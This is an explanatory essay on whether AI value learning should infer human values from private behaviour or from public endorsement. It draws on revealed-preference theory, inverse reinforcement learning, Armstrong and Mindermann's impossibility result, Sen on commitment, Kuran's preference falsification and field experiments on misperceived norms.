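# Should AI learn human values from private behaviour or from what people publicly endorse?

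## What the question asks

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer from human data what goals an AI system should have, instead of writing them by hand. People's private behaviour often conflicts with the norms they defend in public, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide how much weight to give each.

A man might sincerely support norms against public humiliation, and tell his friends so, but read humiliating posts about strangers every night when he is alone. A system that learned from his browsing would conclude that he wants more of these posts, which seems to be a mistake. A town official might publicly affirm a discriminatory local norm because colleagues and voters expect it, but treat everyone as an equal in private. A system that learned from his speeches would adopt the discriminatory norm because it would have no record of how he treats people.

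The reader intentionally acts against their own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, so behaviour looks like the worse guide to their values. Endorsement looks like the worse guide to the official's values, because social pressure leads the official to publicly express a preference they do not privately hold. This is known as preference falsification.

### How a system learns values from people

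A feed that learns from clicks predicts what each user will open, watch or reply to, and shows more of it. Developers who use ratings ask people which of two answers is better, fit a model to those choices, and train an assistant to write answers that the model scores highly. Developers who use written principles have the assistant criticise and revise its own answers according to them, then train it on the revisions.

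All three are in use. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the published code of the social network X's feed estimates the probability of 15 reactions to each post, from likes, replies and reading time to blocks and reports, and combines them into a weighted score. Learning from ratings is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The best-known method built on principles is Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic. One of its early principles, reproduced in the forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment*, is to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". Constitutional AI is a borderline case of value learning because people write the aim down, but such a general phrase leaves the system to work out most of what it requires.

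Clicks and ratings need a bridge from what a person picks to what the person values. The usual one is a rule called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and come closer to perfect as β grows. The AI learns by using the rule in reverse, inferring from the person's choices the utilities that would make those choices likely.

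Suppose the reader can open either a humiliating thread or a news story, and opens the thread nine nights out of ten. Under the rule, with β at 1, the thread's estimated utility is higher than the story's by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. Lowering β means assuming he makes more errors, but this widens the estimated gap, and no positive β reverses it. The rule can account for an occasional slip of the thumb, but not for a man who reliably does what he thinks he should not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this objection, arguing that human departures from the best choice are systematic, not random.

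### Four kinds of evidence

The contrast between private behaviour and public endorsement combines two distinctions. One is whether a person is observed, and the other is whether they are doing something or affirming something. Together, these give four kinds of evidence.

| | Doing | Affirming |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | Private behaviour: the man reads humiliating posts alone at night | Private endorsement: he writes in his diary that such posts are vile |
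| Observed | Public behaviour: a donor gives to a charity that prints its donors' names | Public endorsement: the official defends the discriminatory norm at a council meeting |

A person is "unobserved" if he believes that nobody whose opinion matters to him is watching. This is true of both the reader and the official, even though a website logs everything the reader opens and visitors to the official's office can see how he treats them.

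The same act can be more or less private depending on who can see it. On June 12, 2024, X hid the identity of people who like a post from everyone except the post's author. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used this change to test whether people had been holding back likes because others could see them. The researchers collected 153,704 posts, with over 324 million likes, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They compared likes for accounts that users might not want to be seen liking (politicians, political influencers, people on a list of extremists, OnlyFans creators) with likes for safer accounts, such as singers and gamers. Likes for the risky accounts rose by about 1% relative to the safer ones, with a confidence interval from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise, so the researchers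 detected no effect.

When the same researchers asked 203 users directly, the users did predict a difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated themselves 3 to 5 points more likely to like posts on subjects such as abortion and gun control when likes were private.

This is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that people behave very differently when they are unobserved. Authors could still see who liked their posts, and nearly half of the surveyed users first heard of the change from the survey, so until then they had no reason to act as if their likes were private.

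The usual contrast leaves out private endorsement, which seems to give the answer for both men. The reader condemns humiliation in private as sincerely as he does in public. The official's private views presumably match his private conduct. But private endorsement is also the hardest of the four to collect, because any affirmation that reaches a company's training data has already had an audience.

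### Snap answers and considered ones

The table does not show how much thought went into the evidence. Both behaviour and endorsement can be impulsive or considered. A person may answer a survey without thinking, or spend a year deciding to leave a job. Reflective endorsement is what a person affirms after thinking it over, whether or not anyone else hears it, so it is narrower than endorsement in general.

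Some behaviour hardly involves a choice. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. A change in the paperwork can't plausibly have changed employees' considered views about retirement that much. An AI system that treated either figure as evidence of what employees value would mostly be measuring the effect of the default.

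Ratings have a similar weakness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. A rater's settled conviction about cruelty and mild liking for short paragraphs enter the training data in the same form. So a developer who trusts endorsement over clicks, but collects it through quick ratings, may have replaced one kind of snap judgement with another.

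### Evidence and target

The question can be about evidence (which data best show what somebody values) or about an AI system's alignment target (which of that person's attitudes the system ought to serve). People arguing about private behaviour and public endorsement often drift from one question to the other.

The reader's browsing history is excellent evidence of an appetite. It will probably predict tomorrow night better than anything he says. Someone can grant all of that and still deny that a system should feed the appetite. With the official the gap opens the other way. Someone can be sure that his speeches misreport him and still think that a system working for a town should follow the rules the town affirms openly, not a guess about what its officials secretly believe. (Anyone who holds that view then has to explain why a discriminatory rule does not count.)

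Economists draw much the same distinction. Beshears and colleagues separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They note that people sometimes act, as well as speak, to signal something to others, so they do not assume that behaviour is honest and talk is not. They think self-reports deserve some weight but should not be taken at face value.

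Better evidence about what people do and believe would not settle which values AI should learn. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases this argument on the distinction between facts and values. People can be mistaken in both their behaviour and their beliefs, so studying these is not enough to work out what a system ought to do. Even choosing the data involves a moral judgement, because someone has to decide whether to count everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are plainly unethical.

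It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat the data as the target. A company that asks raters which of two answers is less harmful is not trying to please the raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues interpret RLHF as using the raters' judgments as data from which a machine can learn an approximation of the standard the system should meet.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In 82% of the papers preferences stood in for values, and in 9% principles did. The sample is skewed towards preferences because the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human preferences. Even so, researchers who use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably will have trouble stating the problem here, which is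 that people's preferences and values can differ.

### What a system could serve

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, lists six possible targets. Each would have a system treat the reader differently.

| Target | What the system does | With the reader of humiliating posts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Shows the posts if he asks for them, hides them if he asks for that |
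| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Works out whether "something to unwind with" includes these posts |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Shows him more |
| Ideal or informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Shows what he would pick with a clear view of what the habit does |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Cuts the posts back if they harm him, whatever he says or clicks |
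| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Declines to spread humiliation if his morality, or his society's, condemns it |

Gabriel objects to each of the six options. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences include choices that harm the chooser, wishes to control other people's private lives, and hopes that people have lowered to fit a life of deprivation. They also provide little information about rare situations, such as emergencies. Ideal preferences assume full information and clear reasoning, but some people would still want to hurt others under those conditions. Interests may include things a person isn't entitled to do, such as stealing. Values cover more of what people care about than the other five, but someone has to decide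 which values to use and who gets to choose them.

Unlike the other four, instructions and revealed preferences are each both a kind of data and a kind of target. A developer who picks revealed preferences as the target has also picked behaviour as the evidence, which may be why the two questions are easy to confuse. No record directly contains a person's ideal preferences, interests or values, so a system that serves any of these has to infer them, and both browsing histories and public statements could help. Public endorsement has no row of its own in the table. It comes closest to values "as society defines them", though a society may publicly affirm a norm that few of its members believe in.

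### The main positions

Some people think unobserved behaviour is the best evidence of what humans value, while others put more trust in what people affirm. Beshears and colleagues use both, along with expert advice and the choices of experienced people. They think governments should give advice only where these measures tend to agree.

On the target, the main positions are these:

- A system should serve what people choose. Economists almost always make this assumption when they analyse welfare, according to Beshears and colleagues.
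- It should follow the norms that people affirm openly, where others can hold them to their word.
- It should serve idealized preferences, what people would want under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning.
- It should serve people's interests, even where they neither choose nor endorse what is good for them.
- It should meet the standards that fit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should help to settle those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this view.
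- It should follow principles that come out of a fair process, which its makers can justify to the people it affects. This is the later view of Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*.
- It should serve values that it represents together with the reasons behind them, so that it can tell a lasting commitment from an addiction or a passing fad, as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose.

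## Private behaviour as evidence of values

If a man says that he loves opera but has not bought a ticket in ten years, his friends will probably doubt what he says. The case for learning values from private behaviour starts from this everyday inference. It has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Choices cost the chooser money, time or another option, while words are cheap.
2. A person without an audience has no reason to pose.
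3. So the choices people make when nobody is watching are the best evidence of what they value.
4. So an AI system should learn what to aim at from those choices.

The last step turns evidence of people's values into a target for alignment, so it needs a further reason why a system should serve whatever these choices reveal. The earlier steps also have problems.

### From shopping baskets to reward functions

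In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without guessing what goes on in their heads. If a shopper takes apples when she could have had pears, she has revealed a preference for apples. She is consistent as long as she takes pears only when there are no apples. This is the core of revealed preference theory, although Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that the name covers several sharply different theories. Samuelson's theory doesn't require choices to be made in private, so the idea that they reveal more when nobody is watching is an addition to it.

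Economists later built statistical models that estimate preferences from long series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with very similar ones that computer scientists developed independently. The economists wanted to predict how people would respond to policies that no government had tried. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. One team inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

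Computer scientists had a different problem, which was how to specify what a machine should aim for. A machine trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error to earn a high score, and the rule that assigns the score is its reward function. This rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but it is much less clear what it should be for scrambling an egg. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people and infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. The machine can then pursue that reward in situations its examples didn't cover.

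The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Russell has since proposed three principles for keeping AI under control, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what these are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour". Like the numbered argument, this treats preferences as the target and behaviour as evidence of them, but the uncertainty makes Russell's view more cautious. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them and to let them switch it off. Without that uncertainty, a machine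 that had concluded its user loved gossip would keep supplying it.

### Cheap clicks and private excuses

The premise that people give something up when they make a choice fits some data much better than others. A driver who takes the scenic route gives up minutes. Opening a gossip story takes a second or two and no money, and a company can collect millions of such clicks, so the most plentiful evidence may also be the evidence that people sacrifice least to produce. Public statements can require a large sacrifice. If the town official spoke against the discriminatory norm at a council meeting, he might lose his job, and that one speech would be better evidence of his values than a year of clicks.

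People can also put on an act in private, because they want to think well of themselves. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, cite behavioural research suggesting that people almost never knowingly do what they believe is immoral. They redescribe the act so that it seems acceptable, and after cheating they tend to forget parts of what happened. A man who pads his expenses, alone at his desk, may tell himself that the firm owes him for unpaid overtime. His claim form is evidence that he wanted the money, but it is poor evidence that he approves of stealing, because he doesn't think he is stealing.

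People may also change their behaviour for the system that collects the evidence. Russell models a person and a robot as players in an "assistance game", where the robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences but only the person knows what they are. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may act differently to teach it, for instance by clearing the table more carefully than usual. This helps the robot learn, but it doesn't show how the person behaves when nobody is watching. A developer who wants behaviour without any teaching or posing has to keep people unaware of the recording, which is surveillance and raises its own ethical problems.

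It is also unclear how much people pose when others can see what they do. When X hid users' likes from everyone but the post's author, Chuai and colleagues detected no effect on likes for accounts that are risky to be seen liking.

### Choosing out of commitment

The economist Amartya Sen argues that even a private, well-informed choice that requires sacrifice may be poor evidence of what a person prefers. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objects that revealed preference theorists explain behaviour by preferences that they have defined by that same behaviour. On their definition, an egoist, an altruist and a class militant all maximise their own utility, provided that each is consistent. Only inconsistent choices could count against the theory, and these are hard to identify. Someone who picks gossip on Monday and a book on Tuesday might be inconsistent, but they might equally like variety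 or have changed their mind.

Sen's better-known objection is that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare is only one of them. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, identify three types of motive in Sen's argument: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, using the example of torture. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them.

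A woman might visit her difficult father every Sunday and tell nobody. A system that treated the visits as a simple preference might suggest going on Wednesdays too. But if she goes because she feels she ought to, she may want something very different, such as a nurse who could take over some of the visits. She would be there next Sunday in either case, so the visits alone don't show which kind of help she would want.

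An economist could reply that "preference" covers her sense of duty as well as her pleasures, so she does prefer to go. Sen thinks economists expect too much of a single preference ordering. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says they expect it to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. He writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He would instead let people rank their rankings. The woman could rank her Sundays by how pleasant they would be, and also think it would be wrong to live by that ranking.

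Private behaviour can reflect people's commitments as well as the appetites it is commonly thought to show. People keep their commitments when nobody is watching, for example by donating anonymously or cooking vegetarian dinners for one while still missing bacon. This mix makes it difficult to infer values directly from private choices.

### From choices to rewards

The Boltzmann rule from the previous section connects a person's choices to their preferences. For choices with known outcomes, it is:

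P(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a))

Here a is one of the options, P(a) is the probability that the person picks it, and R(a) is its reward, meaning how much the person values it. The exponential function, exp, turns each reward into a positive number that grows quickly as the reward rises. ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each option's number by the total for all the options gives its probability. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

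Suppose a person chooses each evening between gossip and a book and picks gossip 80% of the time. The rule then gives gossip the higher reward.

The person sometimes picks the book even if they prefer gossip. Rawat and Rust write that economists using these models explain this by assuming that the person always takes the best option but that the observer can't see everything that matters. Perhaps on one night in five the book has reached an exciting chapter. AI researchers who speak of "noisy rationality" instead treat the exceptions as occasional mistakes.

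*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) addresses settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may act on information that never enters the records. A system that learns only from the records may treat a good decision as a bad one and infer the wrong aims. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

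On some evenings, the person may also open gossip automatically, before they have decided anything. Excluding these clicks lowers gossip's share of those that remain.

| Automatic clicks on gossip, per 100 evenings | Deliberate picks of gossip | Deliberate picks of the book | What the person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | Gossip |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | The book |

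If 70 clicks are automatic, only a third of the deliberate picks favour gossip. In general, if automatic clicks account for a share h of all evenings, the share of deliberate picks that favour gossip is (0.8 − h) / (1 − h), which is below one half when h is above 60%.

All three rows fit the browsing record equally well, because each predicts 80 evenings of gossip in every 100. Recording another year of evenings would not help tell them apart. A developer could time the clicks and discard the fastest as mistakes, but some people click fast because they know exactly what they like. The developer would have to decide what counts as a mistake without being able to determine it from the record.

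### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into action and includes all the person's biases and bad habits. Together these produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

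p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, which makes its task as easy as possible. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, given the right planner. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The person in the example might love gossip, hate it or care only about something unrelated, such as stamps, and some planner would explain their browsing in each case.

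A machine that infers the wrong values from behaviour could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which concerns the gap between what a machine achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which this gap is at least half as large as the worst gap possible. The machine cannot rule out that reward function without assumptions about how people turn their values into actions.

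Scientists have a standard response when many theories fit the same data, which is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations are then about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
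- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and gets it wrong every time.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing else. A sensible account of the gossip habit would need more information, such as how strong the habit is and when it takes over.

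Sensible accounts also have opposites that produce the same behaviour. The opposite account reverses everything the person wants and makes the planner aim for the worst instead of the best, and the program is hardly any longer.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include details like these. Even without the conjecture, the mirror-image result means that a system that relies on simplicity has no good basis for choosing between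 a theory of what somebody wants and its exact opposite.

An obvious objection is that people guess what others want all the time, and are often right. In the forum post *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong replies that evolution has given humans similar capacities for empathy. They interpret the evidence using shared assumptions, so their success does not contradict the theorem.

### Assumptions that would help

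Armstrong and Mindermann think machines will also need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. The assumption that people simply choose what they prefer is too strong, although it would be sufficient for inferring values from behaviour. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

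It would be better to assume something about how people go wrong. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that a system that knew both a person's behaviour and their irrationality could deduce their preferences. In the gossip example, this would mean knowing how many clicks are automatic. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that estimates people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

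A wrong assumption about people's errors can badly distort the values inferred from their behaviour, though. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a theorem by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to the wrong reward function. It also cites a finding that, in some settings, tiny errors in the model can cause almost unlimited errors in the reward. The paper's own method learns the model of behaviour from data instead of assuming it. But supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer, so whoever labels them must already know what the people in them value.

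Language models may offer another way to infer values from behaviour, since they have learned many human judgements about motives from text. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one to infer motives from records of people's computer use. For example, a student might have a chatbot do her homework because she has taken on too much, even though she wants to learn the subject. The researchers hope to avoid what Kleinberg and colleagues call the inversion problem, where a system models behaviour but not the mental state behind it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the inferences scored higher than those of an earlier method for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72).

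A developer could also ask people which of their clicks they would take back, though this would mean no longer relying on private behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people fail to notice some of their own biases, and that the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values. But a rough answer may be good enough. In the gossip example, the developer only needs to know whether automatic clicks make up more or less than 60% of the total.

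### Choices against written instructions

None of this shows that people's words are better evidence of their values than their choices are. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment with American adults. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment against an 80% chance of a larger one. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

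The researchers gave the participant's first 13 choices to one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the participant's written instructions to another. They counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted. The agents' decisions could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers dropped six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267.

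| What the agent received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the participant's choices | 73% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point difference is larger than it may seem, because an agent that knew nothing about the participant already got 65%. The choices added nine points to that, and the instructions added six. Two of the more informative choices were enough to match the instructions.

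Ellis and Huang's explanation is that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices, so the preferences could be expressed in writing. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's own. Choices had the biggest advantage for participants who most often broke the standard rules of expected utility, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe. The evidence for this explanation is a little mixed. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions were no better than people's own, although it did well with the ones Claude had written.

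Choices worked better for only 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When participants had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference chose the better one, which was not significantly better than guessing.

However, the measure of success favours choices. An agent succeeded if it predicted what the person chose next, so a mistake that people kept making would count as a preference. In the gossip example, an agent that used the browsing record could predict gossip every evening and be right 80% of the time, while an agent that followed the instruction "help me read more books" would be right 20% of the time, even if the person really wanted to read more. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that stated and revealed preferences may diverge because of a bias towards the present or a wish to look good, and that a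 person's "true preferences may be unclear" in such cases.

The experiment is good evidence that a machine can learn more from people's choices than from their descriptions when they have nothing to hide and little to regret. Few people are ashamed of how they choose between lotteries, and the experiment did not vary whether anyone was watching. It is much weaker evidence about cases like the gossip reader, who may regret their choices.

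### What people do and what they ought to do

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and a system could tell exactly what each person wants, Kim and colleagues would object to building its aims on that, because, like Gabriel, they separate facts from values. If few people told the truth, it wouldn't follow that lying is ethical. They call an AI system "mimetic" if it imitates people, and "anchored" if its makers tie it to values such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while one anchored to honesty would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is.

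Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the inference valid. Kim and colleagues accept this but reject the premise. They cite research showing that most people cheat a little, and argue that a machine that did the same would cause harm. They add that people see values in others that they do not want for themselves, and that it would be odd to want those values in a machine.

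The same problem applies to public endorsement. Kim and colleagues count survey answers and statements of values among the things that a mimetic system might copy, and they don't think voting solves the problem either. In 1838 Pennsylvania's legislators voted to deny Black men the right to vote, after a constitutional convention had backed this by 77 to 45. The people who voted for this did so openly, where others could hold them to it.

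Defenders of private behaviour can accept all of this and make the weaker claim that a system needs behaviour as evidence, though not as the standard it should meet. Kim and colleagues leave room for this in their "hybrid alignment". One of their moral rules is that your reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A man who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it breaks this rule. If everyone did the same, the shop would install security and he could not get away with it. The prediction about the shop, unlike the rule itself, comes from observing people, and Kim and colleagues suggest polling people as a first approximation.

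They also discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate. The same method, they warn, might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people if it had been used on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair's makers therefore had to decide whose behaviour was worth copying.

A system could use the gossip reader's record in the same way, to learn what tempts them and when they read out of habit. It would still need a standard for deciding whether to show them more gossip. Kim and colleagues would add respecting autonomy and maximising utility to their rule about reasons. Many philosophers would dispute that list, so developers taking this approach would have to defend a moral theory as well as their interpretation of the data.

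## Public endorsement, social pressure and shared norms

A developer who distrusts browsing records could train a system on the norms people defend publicly in council minutes, letters to newspapers and posts under their own names. People can think before making these statements, and their neighbours can hold them to what they said. But people may lie about their views if they expect their neighbours to punish them for being honest.

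### How a norm can lose its supporters and survive

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed a theory of it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person deciding what to say in public weighs three payoffs. The intrinsic payoff comes from the outcome, such as living in a town with a fairer rule. The reputational payoff comes from how others react to what the person says. The expressive payoff is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks. People who lie about their views lose that satisfaction and may resent having to lie.

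One voice rarely changes a rule, so in a large group the intrinsic payoff hardly depends on what any one person says. Each person mainly weighs reputation against honesty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the town official loses 4 units of self-respect if he lies about the discriminatory norm and 10 × S units of reputation if he speaks against it, where S is the share of townspeople who publicly support it. He will tell the truth only if S is below 40%. If everyone seems to support the norm, he would lose 10 units by being honest, so he defends the norm, which raises S for the next person who has to decide.

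Small differences in how many critics people need to see before they speak out can determine whether a norm keeps its public support. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, ten sincerely support a norm and 90 privately oppose it. The boldest opponent will speak out once one other person has, the next once two have, and so on up to 90. Nobody has gone first, so all 100 publicly affirm the norm. Then a newcomer who doesn't care what the neighbours think criticises it. The boldest opponent joins in, which makes two critics and is enough for the next, and eventually all 90 have spoken. If the boldest opponent had needed two critics instead of one, the newcomer would have remained the only critic.

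Nobody could have used public statements to tell these two towns apart, or to learn that either had any opponents. Kuran used this kind of reasoning in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise.

A system that learned from the town's speeches before the newcomer arrived would have found unanimous support for a norm that 90% of people opposed. More speeches would not have corrected this error, because everyone who gave one was under the same pressure.

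### Other ways for words and beliefs to part

Several related ideas are easy to confuse with preference falsification.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | Expressing a preference one does not hold, because of social pressure | The official defends the norm to keep his job |
| Self-censorship | Withholding one's opinion | A shopkeeper who dislikes the norm changes the subject |
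| Social desirability bias | Shading survey answers towards what seems respectable | A resident tells an interviewer that she has never followed the norm, though she has |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not | Each opponent thinks he is nearly alone |
| Hypocrisy | Professing a standard that one makes little effort to meet | A councillor preaches equal treatment and turns away tenants |
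| Expressive responding | Giving a survey answer that exaggerates or contradicts one's belief because it is comforting | A resident who hates the mayor blames him for a norm that she knows is older than he is |

These problems need different remedies. Anonymity should help the official and the shopkeeper to be honest, but it would do little about the resident who enjoys blaming the mayor. Pluralistic ignorance can persist even when everyone answers surveys honestly, if nobody tells them the results. Ignoring what people say and copying only their conduct would not always work either, because a system that did this would learn fair treatment from the official but discrimination from the councillor.

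### Counting opinions that nobody has to admit

Researchers can estimate how many people hold an opinion without finding out which people hold it. In a list experiment, they randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same list of policies, except that one group's list also includes a sensitive policy. Each person says how many of the policies they support, but not which ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that residents who see four ordinary policies support 2.1 of them on average. Residents who see the same four plus the discriminatory norm support 2.5. Because the groups are random, they should like the four ordinary policies about equally, so the norm accounts for the difference:

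2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4

This implies that 40% of residents support the norm. If 70% say they support it when a council clerk asks them openly, at least 30% of residents are endorsing a norm they do not support.

The method has some weaknesses. A resident who supports everything on the longer list has to answer "five", which reveals that she supports every item. The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for asking 1,000 people directly. Finally, the result describes the town as a whole, so a developer could learn from it that a norm is less popular than it looks, but not what the official himself believes.

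### What Saudi men thought of each other

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied a gap between private opinion and how it appears in public. In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. The researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in the room. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read his neighbour's screen.

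Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers also asked them to guess how many others in the room agreed, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

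| Outcome | Men who did not see the figure | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

In the last row, sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among the men who had guessed too low and did not rise among the others. The experiment was small, so this difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

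In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Learning this raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%.

The men seem to have answered the researchers honestly. In the national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80%. The men were mistaken about one another's views, which makes this a case of pluralistic ignorance. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had only small misperceptions on average, while those who rarely did had very large ones. Perhaps talking corrected their beliefs, or perhaps men who already knew that their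 friends agreed found the subject easier to raise.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on behaviour alone. Only 4% of men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, so a system that learned from what families did might infer that nearly all the men opposed women doing so. The neighbourhood's apparent opinion would also have been misleading, and an anonymous question was a better guide to the men's views than either.

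Even so, a man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. Only 32% of the men who saw the true figure gave up $5 for the job service. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, based on a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, finds largely the same underestimation but markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

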